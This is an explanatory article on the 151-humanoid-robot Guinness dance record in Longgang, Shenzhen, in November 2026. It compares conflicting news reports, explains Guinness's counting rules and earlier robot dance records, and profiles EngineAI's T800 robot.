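# The Guinness record dance by 151 humanoid robots in Shenzhen, November 2026

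## The record dance and the background to it

On Tuesday 17 November 2026, 151 humanoid robots from several manufacturers danced in Longgang, a district of Shenzhen in southern China, and an official from Guinness World Records announced a world record on the spot. Xinhua's *151 dancing humanoid robots set a Guinness World Record in Shenzhen* (2026) describes the record as the most humanoid robots dancing within one hour. The robots took turns in groups over that hour.

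The fullest account of the day is Antipov's (2026) article *Книга рекордов Гиннесса такого ещё не видела*, for the Russian technology site SecurityLab. The dance was part of the first "CCTV Finance Robot Carnival", a festival named after the finance channel of China's state broadcaster. The organisers had expected 110 robots. The centrepiece of the programme was a group of 20 T800s, a full-size model made by the Shenzhen company EngineAI, which stood in several rows in white and red protective shells. Groups of Unitree G1s and AgiBot X2s joined them.

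Because of its name, the festival can be confused with an earlier robot carnival, which Longgang held from 25 to 27 June with robot football and an AI band. Longgang Media Convergence Group's *Shenzhen hosts robotics carnival, showcasing cutting-edge innovations* (2026) describes the June carnival as the run-up to a robot combat competition. Pictures and figures from June are unrelated to the record.

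Antipov refers only to "the organisers". Akten (2026), in *Çin'de 151 İnsansı Robot Guinness Rekoru Kırdı*, names two organisers, the Longgang district's artificial intelligence bureau and a "robot 6S" shop. This is weak evidence on its own, because Akten's Turkish news site uses AI to rewrite other outlets' reports, in this case one from the site Webtekno. But the attribution is plausible, because both bodies exist and the shop is on the block where the robots danced.

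### The robot block

The place is a street in Galaxy World, a business park in Bantian, Longgang. Xinhua's *A look at China's first robot block in Shenzhen* (2026) describes it as a combination of robot theatre, testing grounds and industrial park, though to a visitor it looks more like a shopping street. People's Daily Online's *A Shenzhen Retrospective* (2026) calls it the "AIR Robot Block", a place to show and sell new robots and AI products. In *这条机器人街区有多好逛？*, 林 (2026) describes walking along it the day before the record and finding a supermarket for robot parts, a police post with a robot on duty, a stair-climbing robot and robot drummers.

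Chinese car dealers call a full-service showroom a 4S shop, for sales, spare parts, service and survey (collecting customers' feedback). The 6S robot shop adds hire and customisation, according to 颜 (2026), in *什么样的街区让外籍嘉宾感慨“科幻电影走进了现实”？*, who counted nearly 70 brands there. The shop opened in July 2025. A year later its chief executive, Lin Feng, told 刘 (2026), in *全球首家机器人6S店发布九大合作场景*, that the business had more than 20 shops across China. Lin said the shop had only a few robots on opening day, and that robots that used to stumble could now turn somersaults and box.

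The robots were of several makes, possibly because they came from the shop, which carries many brands and has a hire business. Neither Antipov nor Akten states who owned them.

Robots had also danced on the block before. When guests toured it in June, 颜 watched a group of robots dance outside the shop and gave the timing error between them as less than 0.1 seconds. Xinhua photographed robots there the same day performing the Yingge, a folk dance of Guangdong province. Xinhua's photo set *A glimpse of humanoid robots in Shenzhen, China's Guangdong* (2025) shows a humanoid dancing in front of a robot 6S store in October 2025 and an EngineAI robot at such a store. The November event was a much larger version of an act that shops already used to draw crowds.

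The Longgang district government has its own reason to want the crowd, a strategy it calls "All in AI" and has followed since 2025. It has set up a bureau for artificial intelligence and robots, which *从创意到出样只要48小时，人工智能6S店从深圳火到海外* (颜, 2026) describes as the first in China, and adopted a three-year plan. By 2030, the end of China's current five-year plan, the district wants AI to be deeply used in more than 80% of its key industries and related business to be worth over 100 billion yuan. A shop next to the robot shop sells AI products such as translation devices and smart glasses, and had 300,000 visitors in its first year, 30,000 from abroad.

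### Why that week

Shenzhen was about to host a summit of the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), a group of 21 economies around the Pacific that includes China, the United States and Japan. Коммерсантъ's *Танцующие китайские роботы попали в Книгу рекордов Гиннесса* (2026) describes the summit as the 33rd. Antipov dates it to 18–19 November, so the robots danced the day before it began.

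林 reported that the summit's media centre published a list of routes for foreign reporters to visit, under the headings of technology, culture, ecology and city life, and that the robot block was one of the technology routes. In June, more than 180 guests of an APEC forum for small businesses had already toured the block in Longgang. Longgang Media Convergence Group's *APEC SME delegates explore robot innovation in Longgang, Shenzhen* (2026) lists officials, entrepreneurs and scholars among them.

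Chinese outlets were open about the purpose of the dance. 中华网's *深圳151台机器人齐舞破吉尼斯纪录 科技大秀震撼全球* (2026), a blogger's post on a news portal, calls the intention behind the timing obvious. According to the post, the audience included foreign guests and journalists, and the robots changed formation to spell out "APEC". 王 (2026) wrote in *APEC-Woche*, for the state portal China.org.cn, that Shenzhen had shown the world how China's humanoid robot industry was developing.

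Longgang was also competing for attention within Shenzhen. On 19 November Leju, a company from the neighbouring district of Longhua, put on a robot group dance right beside the media centre. One of its models, Kuafu, presented the show in two languages, and another, Luban, performed six pieces ranging from ballet to street dance. *一场机器人群舞 跳出龙华产业底气* (2026), published by Longhua's own news site, 龙华网, moves quickly from the dance to the number of AI and robot companies in the district (607) and the 100 million yuan that a district fund has invested in Leju. In the media centre, seven robots from the Shenzhen startup Ai² Robotics served drinks to journalists for seven days in a row, according to Xinhua's *Tech innovator advances embodied intelligence with productivity-oriented robots* (2026). The record dance was the largest of several robot shows that week, and local governments with money and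 targets in the industry backed at least some of them.

### Why two legs are hard

Manufacturers use the word "humanoid" loosely to include machines with a human-like upper body on a wheeled base, which stay upright with their motors off. The T800, the G1 and the X2 stand and step on two legs, so they fall over as soon as their controllers stop working.

Humanoid robots are hard to balance because they have a small base. A robot standing still can push only against the patch of ground under and between its feet, and it cannot pull on the floor. Its centre of mass, the balance point of its weight, is high above that patch.

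A simple model gives an idea of how little time there is. Treat the robot as a weight on top of a stick that pivots at the ankle. If the weight is at height *h* and has drifted a distance *x* to one side of the pivot, gravity accelerates it further to that side at a rate of about (*g*/*h*)·*x*, where *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared. The further the robot leans, the harder gravity pushes it over. A lean that starts from rest at *x*₀ grows as

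*x*(*t*) = *x*₀ · cosh(*t* · √(*g*/*h*)),

where cosh is a function that starts at 1 and soon grows exponentially.

If the robot's centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the ground, a reasonable guess for one as tall as an adult, an error of 1 centimetre grows to 2.7 centimetres after half a second and almost 14 centimetres after a second, roughly the distance from ankle to toe. By then the ankles can no longer push the robot back upright, and it has to step or fall.

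So the controller has to detect and correct the error many times within that second. Huang Siyuan of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence lists the necessary sensors in *机器人跳群舞,有啥“基本功”*, a 环球网 article about the robot dances at the World Humanoid Robot Games of August 2025. Inertial sensors measure the body's tilt and rotation, force sensors measure the contact under the soles, and cameras detect the terrain and the other robots. The robot has to turn these readings into new movements within milliseconds.

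Dancing makes each part of this worse. Every swing of an arm shifts the centre of mass, and lifting a foot leaves only one sole to balance on. A team with nine robots in terracotta warrior armour won the group dance at those games. Its robots kept falling over mid-dance when training began, according to Lou Kaiqi, a manager at the company that supplied them. Its engineers fitted more powerful motors and a stronger power supply, loosened some of the motors' limits and reworked the control software.

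### The three models

The **T800**, EngineAI's full-size humanoid, is 173 centimetres tall and weighs about 75 kilograms. It is the only adult-sized model of the three, and according to Коммерсантъ it led the dancing robots.

The **G1** is much smaller, at about 1.3 metres tall and 35 kilograms. Its maker, Unitree, started in 2016 and shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, more than any other company, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). Before Longgang, six G1s danced at a concert by the pop singer Wang Leehom in Chengdu, according to China Daily's *Robots take center stage* (2026).

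The **X2**, from the Shanghai company AgiBot, is close to the G1 in height and weight. AgiBot's taller model, the A2, holds a Guinness record for walking 106 kilometres from Suzhou to Shanghai over three days. The Standard covered the walk in *Chinese humanoid robots three day walk sets world record*.

Antipov does not say how many G1s and X2s danced. If those two models made up most of the other 131 robots, the typical dancer in Longgang was about as tall as an eight-year-old child. In the stick model, a shorter robot tips over faster. With the centre of mass at 0.7 metres, the same 1-centimetre error grows to about 21 centimetres in a second. But a shorter robot also lands more softly. A falling T800 releases close to three times as much energy as a G1, so its fall is more dangerous in a tight formation.

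### Guinness World Records

Guinness World Records began in 1955 as a reference book from the Guinness brewery, meant to settle arguments in pubs, and is now a company that keeps a register of record titles, each with its own written rules. Organisers apply for an existing title or propose a new one, receive the rules, and then either send in evidence such as video and witness statements or pay for an adjudicator to attend, check the attempt against the rules and announce the result on site. They can also pay for faster handling of an application and for help in planning the event. Payment does not guarantee a record, and adjudicators do reject attempts, but the organiser chooses the title, place and date, so an attempt is usually also a publicity event. What the adjudicator checks depends on the title. At an earlier mass dance of knee-high robots in Guangdong, officials walked up and down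 to see whether the machines kept to the beat, and only those that completed the routine counted towards the total, according to IBTimes UK's *Watch 1,069 dancing robots set a new Guinness World Record*. The May 2026 record for an industrial robot in Shanghai was for a payload of 5,000.36 kilograms, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai robot sets Guinness payload record* (2026). In Longgang the adjudicator was Xiong Wen, and the record was for the number of robots.

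## What the news reports say and where they disagree

The reports agree on the number of robots, 151, but differ on which robots danced, whether they all danced at once, and which record they beat. The most impressive version describes 151 adult-sized T800s moving in unison, while the most detailed describes 20 T800s and a much larger number of other robots taking turns.

Chinese state media published very little. Xinhua's English item of 18 November is two sentences long and names no maker or model. The agency repeated it in Russian the next day as *151 танцующий гуманоидный робот установил мировой рекорд Гиннесса в Шэньчжэне* (2026). 王's item for China.org.cn is only slightly longer and also names no models.

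Outlets outside China mostly copied from one another. The Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ credited Le Figaro, and the Russian technology site 3DNews credited Коммерсантъ. Akten's Turkish article is a rewrite of one on Webtekno. The Italian site TecnoAndroid published Galluccio's (2026) *Robot umanoidi da Guinness* on 29 November.

| Report | Date in November | Number of T800s | Did all 151 dance at once? | Record beaten |
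|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xinhua | 18 | no model named | "within one hour" | none named |
| 中华网 (China.com) | 18 | no model named | yes | "the Guinness record", no details |
| Коммерсантъ, citing Le Figaro | 18 | one, leading the group | implied ("synchronous dance") | 110 robots |
| 3DNews, citing Коммерсантъ | 18 or later | 151, in the headline | — | — |
| Akten (Meedye) | 19 | 20 | implied | none named |
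| 王 (China.org.cn) | 20 | no model named | "within just one hour" | none named |
| Antipov (SecurityLab) | 22 | 20 | no, in groups | none named |
| Galluccio (TecnoAndroid) | 29 | no figure; several makers | yes | an earlier Chinese record |

### How one T800 became 151

Коммерсантъ wrote that a full-size T800 "headed" the group of dancing robots, which, taken literally, means one T800. 3DNews cited that report but wrote that T800s formed the group, and put "151 T800" in its headline. The Коммерсантъ report does not support that headline.

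This probably happened because Коммерсантъ named no other model and gave much of its short text to the T800's height, weight and possible uses. It gave only one total, so anyone relying on it could easily have assumed that all the robots counted were T800s.

The single T800 may be a translation error. If Le Figaro's French text had the robots "led by the T800", meaning that this model was the main attraction, a translator could have taken it to mean one robot at the front. Le Figaro's item, also of 18 November, ran under a headline about pictures of a record for "synchronised dance". It appeared in the paper's news-flash section, which relies heavily on agency material, so the chain of reports may have started with an agency video.

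Antipov and Akten both report 20 T800s, or 13% of the 151 robots. They probably share a source, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Both name the same three models, say the organisers hoped for 110 robots, and mention millisecond timing. Antipov takes the timing claim from a report of 18 November on Gasgoo, a Chinese news site for the car industry, which attributes it to the developers. The count of 20 may well come from EngineAI too.

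In this case, a company source would make the figure more believable, because EngineAI had good reason to advertise as many T800s as it could. Antipov describes the event as the company's first public demonstration of full-size T800s under group control, and a company announcing that would be unlikely to leave out another 131 of its own robots.

No report breaks down those 131 by model. Akten introduces the three models with the Turkish for "such as", so there may have been a fourth. The best available count is therefore 20 T800s and 131 others, mostly or entirely G1s and X2s, in an unknown ratio.

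### Did they all dance together?

Several outlets wrote that the robots danced in unison. Galluccio is the most emphatic, writing that they moved in time, all together, at the same moment. The blogger's post on 中华网 describes them lining up neatly and dancing in step. The Hindi service of China Radio International, a Chinese state broadcaster, ran a report with a headline that begins "When 151 robots danced together" (*जब 151 रोबोट्स ने एक साथ नृत्य किया*, 2026) and a summary that describes them standing in line like a wall.

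Only Antipov addresses the question directly, and he answers no. He writes that each group took its own turn and had to dance in time for at least a minute.

Xinhua's wording supports him, and Xinhua probably didn't get it from the same source. A title for dancing "within one hour" makes little sense if all the robots dance at once. Three weeks earlier, Xinhua's *110 humanoid robots set dance world record* (2026) described a record set in the city of Jinan differently, as the most humanoid robots "dancing simultaneously". The two Xinhua reports are better evidence for the group version than anything on the other side, where nobody explains how they know that all 151 robots moved together.

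The mistake may have begun before the event. Sun and Ding (2026) visited the street for the state-run Global Times on 16 November, and *From 'Shenzhen speed' to humanoid robots* reported a plan for 150 robots to perform "a continuous coordinated movement for one hour". This could describe a relay in which at least one group is always dancing, though most readers would picture all 150 robots dancing non-stop, side by side. 王 made a different mistake with the phrase "within just one hour", which presents the period for counting robots as an impressive speed.

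Photographs could have added to the confusion if groups waited for their turn in rows on the same street, because a wide shot would show far more robots than were dancing. The "wall" in the Hindi summary could be these waiting robots, or a dance the groups performed together outside the official attempt.

Akten's article contains a similar exaggeration. According to the main text, EngineAI's own system keeps the 20 T800s in time with one another. Further down, the article applies the millisecond timing to robots from different manufacturers and concludes that mixed fleets could work together in factories. Nothing in the article supports that step. If the robots danced in groups of a single make, the manufacturers' systems may never have had to work together.

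### The number 110

Коммерсантъ reports 110 as the previous record, but Antipov, Akten and Galluccio report it as the number of robots the organisers had hoped for.

On 24 October, 110 of AgiBot's A3 humanoids set a record by dancing simultaneously in Jinan, according to Global Times' *110 humanoid robots set Guinness world record for synchronized dancing in China* (2026). *智元110台人形机器人同时跳舞，创吉尼斯世界纪录* (每日经济新闻, 2026) also describes the title as one for dancing "at the same time". The one-hour title from Shenzhen is a separate record, so the 151 robots there did not beat the 110 in Jinan, although Коммерсантъ treats them as if they did. Galluccio writes that the Shenzhen dance wiped out an earlier record that already belonged to China, which is probably the same mistake.

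Galluccio reports that the organisers aimed for 110 robots and ended up with 151. That target is also doubtful, because Sun and Ding reported on the evening before that the plan was for 150, one fewer than the final total. The organisers may have raised an early target of 110, or somebody may have confused the target with the Jinan record.

Galluccio adds that 151 robots took part and all of them finished, and Akten says they made no errors. Both may have mistaken the official total for the number that started. Brown reports in *Watch 1,069 Dancing Robots Break a World Record* that some robots fell over at the mass dance in Guangdong, where only finishers counted. If the adjudicator in Longgang applied the same rule, the total of 151 includes only the robots that finished, and more may have started. But the plan was for 150, which suggests that few robots failed, unless the organisers brought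 many spares.

### Did they spell "APEC"?

The claim that the robots changed formation to spell out "APEC" appears only in the post on the portal 中华网, which credits the text to an account on Baijiahao, a blogging platform. The blogger gives no source for the claim.

Xinhua and 王 both link the dance to the summit, but neither mentions letters. State media would have had good reason to mention them, but both reports are so short that the omission means little. Antipov doesn't mention them either, and his omission is more significant because he describes the rows of T800s, the colour of their shells and the timing of the show around the summit.

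Spelling "APEC" would take about 35 robots even on a coarse grid, with each letter three robots wide and five deep. The only group whose size anyone reports had 20, so the letters would have needed a larger group or several groups at once.

The claim could still be true. The organisers could have arranged robots in letters for a photograph, before or after the official hour, without having them walk into position. But so far the only source is one blogger, with no picture or second witness to support the claim.

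### Were they the first humanoids in a world record?

Коммерсантъ also wrote that humanoid robots had never before taken part in setting a world record. This is wrong, because the 110 robots of the "previous record" in the same report were humanoids. AgiBot's A2 had set its walking record before that. The robots in Guangdong, which were about 43 centimetres tall, also count if one accepts Brown's description of them as humanoid.

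The sentence directly follows the description of the T800, so it may be a garbled version of a more modest claim. Antipov's "first" refers to EngineAI showing a group of its own full-size robots in public, which does not conflict with anything other companies had done before.

### Who was there, and what video would settle

The best-informed reports are second-hand. Antipov wrote from other people's material, linking to Chinese pages for the rules, EngineAI's claims and the connection with the summit. He carefully points out where the organisers and EngineAI disclosed too little to support a conclusion, but if the Chinese pages miscounted the T800s, his count is wrong too. Akten's article is one step further from the original sources, and its picture is the site's own illustration.

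The outlets closest to the event wrote the least about it. Xinhua and 王 published video with a few sentences of text. Sun and Ding went to the street and quoted the manager of the robot shop, but they were there the day before the dance. The post on 中华网 includes several photographs, but the blogger could have written the text without being there. Коммерсантъ embedded a video next to text it credited to Le Figaro. CCTV Finance, whose name is part of the festival's name, may well have filmed the whole hour.

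Short clips cannot settle the main disagreement, because an editor can cut between groups and make them look like a single dance. An uncut recording from a fixed camera that covers the whole dancing area would show how many robots were moving at any moment. The T800s would be easy to count by their height and shells. The recording would also show how many robots fell, whether any appeared in two groups, and whether the letters formed during the official hour. It would be less useful for checking EngineAI's timing. Ordinary video has 25 or 30 frames a second, and the 33 to 40 milliseconds between frames are far too long to confirm that the robots were in step to the millisecond.

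## What Guinness counted, and the robot dance records before it

Robots could take turns in groups for the one-hour title. According to Antipov, each robot had to be more than 80 centimetres tall and of a model on sale. The official total is the sum of all the groups that danced in time for at least a minute within the hour.

Guinness does not seem to have published a record page for this title, though it has pages for other humanoid records. *Longest journey walked by a humanoid robot*, for example, lists AgiBot as the holder and gives the distance and dates. The closest thing to an official wording is Xinhua's, which puts "dancing" in quotation marks. A record page would also show who holds the title, which may not be EngineAI or any other manufacturer, because Guinness can credit the organiser of an attempt. An Italian telecoms company holds a dancing-robot record set with robots built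 by a Chinese company.

The full rules are probably not public. According to Guinness World Records' *How are records measured?*, applicants find them on their account page. Antipov's version of the rules, for which he links to a Chinese web page, may well be incomplete. It includes no minimum group size, for example, and does not cover whether a person may steer the robots or whether a group that fails may try again.

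### How many robots had to dance at once

Suppose the groups danced one after another for exactly one minute each. All the turns have to fit into 60 minutes. Robots dancing alone would need 151 minutes and pairs would need 76, so the smallest group size that fits is three. Fifty groups of three and a single robot at the end would take 51 minutes, which leaves nine minutes for getting robots on and off.

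| Robots per group | Turns needed | Minutes of dancing | Time for each changeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51 | 51 | 11 seconds |
| 10 | 16 | 16 | 2 minutes 56 seconds |
| 20 | 8 | 8 | 7 minutes 26 seconds |
| 50 | 4 | 4 | 18 minutes 40 seconds |
| 151 | 1 | 1 | — |

An 11-second changeover is hardly realistic unless the next group is already in place. With groups of 20, the organisers would have had plenty of time, and each group could have danced for several minutes.

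The minimum of three holds even if some groups overlapped. If 151 robots each dance for at least a minute within a 60-minute period, an average of at least 2.5 robots are dancing at any moment, so at some point at least three must have been dancing at once. The official total is compatible with any maximum from three to 151. The best clue to how many actually danced at once is the group of 20 T800s, though some of the G1 or X2 groups may have been larger.

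This also affects what a challenger would have to do. If each turn lasts a minute and each changeover takes *c* minutes, the number of turns that fit into the hour is (60 + *c*)/(1 + *c*), rounded down. With two-minute changeovers, 20 turns fit, so groups of 20 would total 400 robots. A challenger could therefore beat 151 without controlling more than 20 robots at a time, but would need many working robots and a well-organised queue.

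### The small robots of 2016 to 2018

By then, Guinness had been counting dancing robots for ten years under an older title, "Most robots dancing simultaneously", which is open to robots of any kind. Those records involved many more than 151 robots, but much smaller ones.

UBTECH, a Shenzhen company, set the first of these records in February 2016, when 540 of its Alpha 1S robots danced behind the singer Sun Nan in the Spring Festival Gala, state broadcaster CCTV's new-year show. Swatman's *Watch 540 robots perform flawless record-breaking dance routine for Chinese TV show*, on Guinness's website, reports that the robots were 39.8 centimetres tall and weighed about 1.5 kilograms, and that a team of 24 set them up. It gives the location as Shenzhen, but That's Mags' *1,069 Dancing Robots Break World Record in Guangzhou* gives it as Guangzhou, which is more likely because the gala had a branch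 stage there that year.

Ever Win, a company from Qingdao, almost doubled the record to 1,007 robots at the city's beer festival on the last weekend of July 2016. Swatman reports in *1,007 dancing robots break world record in China* that one mobile phone controlled all the robots, which were 43.8 centimetres tall. Each had to dance for a full minute to count, the same minimum as in Shenzhen ten years later. The company's chief technology officer said the robots used encryption to reduce radio interference from nearby phones and Bluetooth devices. According to Business Insider's *1,007 synchronized dancing robots just broke a world record*, 1,040 robots started, but some fell over or did not work.

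Knee-high Dobi robots from WL Intelligent Technology set the next record with a mass dance in Guangzhou, Guangdong, on 17 August 2017, according to ChannelNews' *World Record Broken*. IBTimes UK reported that 1,100 robots started and 1,069 finished.

Guinness World Records' *Most robots dancing simultaneously* confirms the Italian record, which the telecoms company TIM set with 1,372 robots in Rome on 1 February 2018. TIM used UBTECH's Alpha 1S, the same model as in the 2016 gala. According to Swatman's *Watch more than 1,300 robots dance simultaneously to break a world record*, the adjudicator, Lorenzo Veltri, checked that all the robots were dancing at the same time and excluded any that fell. Guinness still listed the record in March 2026, so it seems nobody had beaten it in eight years.

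| Date | Place | Robot and height | Started | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | Guangzhou (Shenzhen, according to Guinness) | Alpha 1S, 39.8 cm | unknown | 540 |
| Last weekend of July 2016 | Qingdao | QRC-2, 43.8 cm | 1,040 | 1,007 |
| 17 August 2017 | Guangzhou | Dobi, about 43 cm | 1,100 | 1,069 |
| 1 February 2018 | Rome | Alpha 1S, just under 40 cm | unknown | 1,372 |
| 24 October 2026 (simultaneous title) | Jinan | AgiBot A3, full-size | 110, if the report of no errors is right | 110 |
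| 17 November 2026 (one-hour title) | Shenzhen | T800, G1 and X2, about 1.3 to 1.73 m | unknown | 151 |

The 80-centimetre minimum in Shenzhen would have excluded every robot in the first four rows, since none was much taller than 40 centimetres. The difference in weight is even larger. The 1,372 robots in Rome weighed about 2 tonnes in total, while the 151 in Shenzhen weighed about 6 tonnes, if the 131 smaller ones each weighed about as much as a G1.

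It is also easier to make small robots dance. Toys of this kind usually have large feet for their height and replay stored joint positions, so they need little or no active balancing. IBTimes UK noticed that some of the Dobis fell over and continued the routine on their backs, as one would expect of a machine that replays its moves without responding to its own position. A fall hardly matters for a robot that weighs about 2 kilograms and, according to Brown, cost just over 200 dollars. At that price, all 1,069 Dobis would have cost about 214,000 dollars at retail, which a company could treat as an advertising expense.

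Cai Weidong, the general manager of WL Intelligent Technology, told ChannelNews that the record was a way to prove Dobi was not just a toy. The record was weak proof, because the older title had no reported size limit, so a company could win it by using more toys than the previous record holder.

### Falls and second chances

About 3% of the robots dropped out in both Qingdao (33 of 1,040) and Guangzhou (31 of 1,100). These are the only two robot dance records for which we know both how many robots started and how many dropped out, and they are a rough standard for comparing the later ones.

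In Jinan, all 110 robots reportedly finished a dance of 5 minutes 43 seconds. If each robot had a 3% chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance of a perfect run would have been 0.97^110, or about 3.5%. So AgiBot's robots were probably more reliable than the toys, even though their dance was longer and their bodies were harder to balance. The reports of an error-free run rely heavily on information from the company, but IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, also reports that an adjudicator on site confirmed the final count of 110.

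We can infer less about Shenzhen from the same reasoning. At a failure rate of 3%, four or five of the 151 robots would have failed, and the organisers could have covered that with a few spares. If the rules also allowed a robot that fell to return with a later group during the hour, only about one robot in a thousand would have failed twice at that rate. In a simultaneous dance, a robot that falls halfway through is out, and the organisers can only repeat the whole attempt.

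### Did 151 beat 110?

The dance in Jinan won a separate title, the simultaneous title, but the two results still allow a comparison in one direction.

A dance that wins the simultaneous title would usually meet the one-hour rules too, since all its robots dance for more than a minute within the same hour. AgiBot's A3 is a full-size robot, and the company describes the ones in Jinan as production models. If the organisers had entered the Jinan dance for the one-hour title, it would probably have counted as 110 robots. So more large humanoids probably danced within an hour in Shenzhen than in Jinan.

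Under the simultaneous title, only the robots in Shenzhen's largest group would have counted. If that was the group of T800s, the score would have been 20, less than a fifth of the number in Jinan.

The Jinan record probably had a size limit too. Guinness's own article on the Rome record calls the 1,372 Alpha 1S robots there humanoids. If a human shape had been enough, 110 robots in Jinan would not have set a record for humanoids dancing simultaneously. Guinness must have excluded the Rome robots somehow, and a minimum height like the one in Shenzhen is the most obvious way.

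The figure of 110 could have been a minimum set by Guinness, though no one describes it as one. Antipov gives it as the target of the organisers in Shenzhen. A new title has no previous holder, so Guinness researches a minimum that the first applicant has to beat, according to a wikiHow guide, *Apply for a Guinness World Record*. If Guinness had looked for the largest number of big humanoids that had ever danced within an hour, it would have found the 110 in Jinan. Коммерсантъ could then have mistaken the minimum for an old record, and Antipov for a target.

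This would explain both versions, and it would fit the plan for 150 robots that Global Times reported the day before, since organisers who have to beat 110 would want a margin. But wikiHow is a weak source on Guinness's procedures, and the 24 days between the two events left little time to set a minimum and collect the robots. There is no good reason to call 110 an official minimum without the guidelines or a statement from the organisers.

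### Narrow titles

Guinness accepts a title only if people can measure it, verify it, attempt it under the same rules and beat it later. Guinness World Records says a title must also depend on a single variable, which rules out titles such as "best" or "most talented". In Shenzhen the variable was the number of robots. Under the rules as reported, a robot that swayed in time for a minute counted as much as one that jumped and spun.

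New titles have to fit one of the established types in Guinness World Records' *Guide to record formats*, but that still leaves a lot of room for adding conditions. In May 2025, for example, a commercial management company and a celebrity coach in Shanghai set the record for *Most people performing fitness dance online and in a single venue simultaneously*, with 1,124 people. A much larger class would apparently not qualify if nobody took part online.

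Each condition reduces the competition. A company that wanted the record for dancing robots of any kind in November 2026 had to beat 1,372, unless someone had raised it since March. For large humanoids dancing simultaneously, it had to beat 110. No report names an earlier holder of the record for large humanoids dancing within an hour, so the organisers in Shenzhen may have had no record to beat.

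Some of the conditions make the title more meaningful. Without the height limit, someone could break the record with toy robots, and the count would tell us little about large humanoids. Requiring models that are on sale excludes prototypes that only their inventors can operate, although a maker could still tune a commercial model specially for the event. But the rule that lets the organisers add up separate dances weakens the record as evidence about controlling large groups.

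### What Guinness checks and what it sells

Guinness reviews evidence, sends adjudicators, consults outside experts if necessary, and has a procedure for reviews and appeals, according to its page *Guinness World Records Review & Appeals Process*.

Organisers pay for an adjudicator both to judge the attempt and to make it look good. Guinness World Records' *The GWR Official Adjudicator* tells businesses that an adjudicator "adds prestige and authenticity to your event" and provides photo opportunities. It says there are 69 adjudicators and describes them as accomplished public speakers with full media training.

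At the earlier robot dance in Qingdao, Ever Win wanted to promote its products, but the adjudicator, Angela Wu, did not count every robot the company had put out. A technology expert from a robot association witnessed the attempt. The adjudication in Guangzhou was similarly strict. These deductions are good evidence that Guinness counts properly at promotional events. They are weaker evidence that it would refuse a paying customer a record, because both companies still broke the existing one, by 467 robots in Qingdao and 62 in Guangzhou.

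A podcast from the University of Washington Information School more broadly accuses Guinness of helping authoritarian governments improve their reputations with "entirely contrived records", and points out that Guinness sets the rules itself. Its examples come from countries such as Egypt, Russia and Turkmenistan, but the criticism also fits the Shenzhen dance, which a district government reportedly helped to organise just before an international summit. This is a good reason to doubt that the title measures anything important, but it does not make the count of 151 less believable.

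The main risk to the count is that robots appearing in groups could be counted twice. Twenty robots that came out eight times would make 160 appearances. Guinness has the same problem with human crowds. RNZ's *The work of being one of the Guinness World Record adjudicators* describes the precautions Brian Sobel took when he adjudicated a haka with more than 6,000 people at Eden Park in New Zealand. He had 120 spotters and a count from about 60 angles, and the organisers registered people several times with turnstiles and QR codes. The adjudicator in Shenzhen, Xiong Wen, had an easier job because there were far fewer participants, and they came out in groups and presumably had serial numbers. None of the reports explains how he kept track of them, but one careful person with a list could count 151 robots.

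## The T800: what its maker claims and what others have seen

The 20 T800s were the heaviest machines in the Longgang dance, and much of what reporters wrote about them came from the manufacturer. Information about the model comes from the company's own videos, events where outsiders could watch it, and a specification sheet, which is the most detailed of these sources and the hardest to check.

### The company

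Zhao Tongyang founded EngineAI in October 2023. He has a background at the electric-car maker Xpeng, according to *前小鹏系创业者掌舵 百亿估值众擎机器人拟赴港IPO* (Li, 2026). According to a press release of 29 May (EngineAI, 2026), the company had its first test machine in 2024 and built hundreds of a smaller humanoid, the PM01, in 2025. The company also says the PM01 was the first humanoid to do a front flip.

Li reports that EngineAI, valued in the article's headline at more than 10 billion yuan (about 1.4 billion dollars), has applied confidentially to list its shares in Hong Kong. Zeng, Yang and Qi (2026) report in *首批“河南造”众擎T800人形机器人正式下线* that Henan province's investment group and three partners from the cities of Zhengzhou and Luoyang have bought into the company and got it to put its global production base in Zhengzhou. So EngineAI had investors to impress throughout 2026, which is a reason to be careful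 with its figures.

### Price

EngineAI showed a prototype of the T800 at the 2025 World Robot Conference in Beijing and launched the robot on 2 December 2025 with a press release (EngineAI, 2025). Notebookcheck gave the starting price as 180,000 yuan, about 25,000 dollars. In July 2026, *A damaged robot continued fighting after losing its head-mounted sensors* (Udinmwen, 2026) put the figure at 50,000 dollars.

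The two prices may be for different versions of the T800. EngineAI's specification sheet lists four versions, and the differences between them are more than cosmetic. The lidar listed in the table below is a laser scanner that measures distances.

| Edition | Joints in the body | Joints in the hands | Lidar | Owner can write software for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 25 | none | no | no |
| Open Source | 25 | none | yes | yes |
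| Pro | 29 | 14 | yes | yes |
| Max | 32 | 14 | yes | yes |

Notebookcheck listed the starting price of 25,000 dollars alongside 29 joints, jointed hands and lidar, which are features of the Pro. If the cheapest model at launch was today's Basic edition, a robot at that price has none of these features. The sheet gives the Pro's total as 29 joints, but its figures for the neck, waist, arms and legs add up to 30.

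### How many are there?

There is no public figure for how many T800s had been sold or delivered by late 2026. According to Sharma, the company promised the first shipments by 2 June. On 22 May it announced that the first batch had left a new production line in Shenzhen (EngineAI, 2026). A second line, in Zhengzhou, produced its first T800s on 24 July.

EngineAI says the Shenzhen line can finish a robot every 15 minutes and claims a "10,000-unit" delivery capability. These figures are consistent, since at four robots an hour, 10,000 robots would take 2,500 hours, or 250 ten-hour working days. But they describe how fast the line could run if it had enough parts and orders. The company also says each robot must pass 79 inspections and 46 simulated working conditions before delivery, but it doesn't say what share fail.

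EngineAI's filing is confidential, so there is no prospectus yet to settle the question. Without one, Huxiu's *宇树科技IPO定价610亿元，人形机器人公司排队上市面临估值检验* (2026) points out, outsiders cannot tell who bought the company's robots or how it books the revenue. The article adds that a robot that has been produced has not necessarily been sold or, if sold, put to work.

Many of the T800s seen in public were probably not ordinary sales. EngineAI lends them free to teams in its own fighting league, according to Shenzhen Daily's *World’s first humanoid robot combat league launched in SZ* (2026). Counting one robot for each of the league's 32 teams, ten at a show in Riyadh and the 20 in Longgang gives 62, though some may be counted twice. Public appearances account for dozens of robots rather than thousands, but the real total could be far higher.

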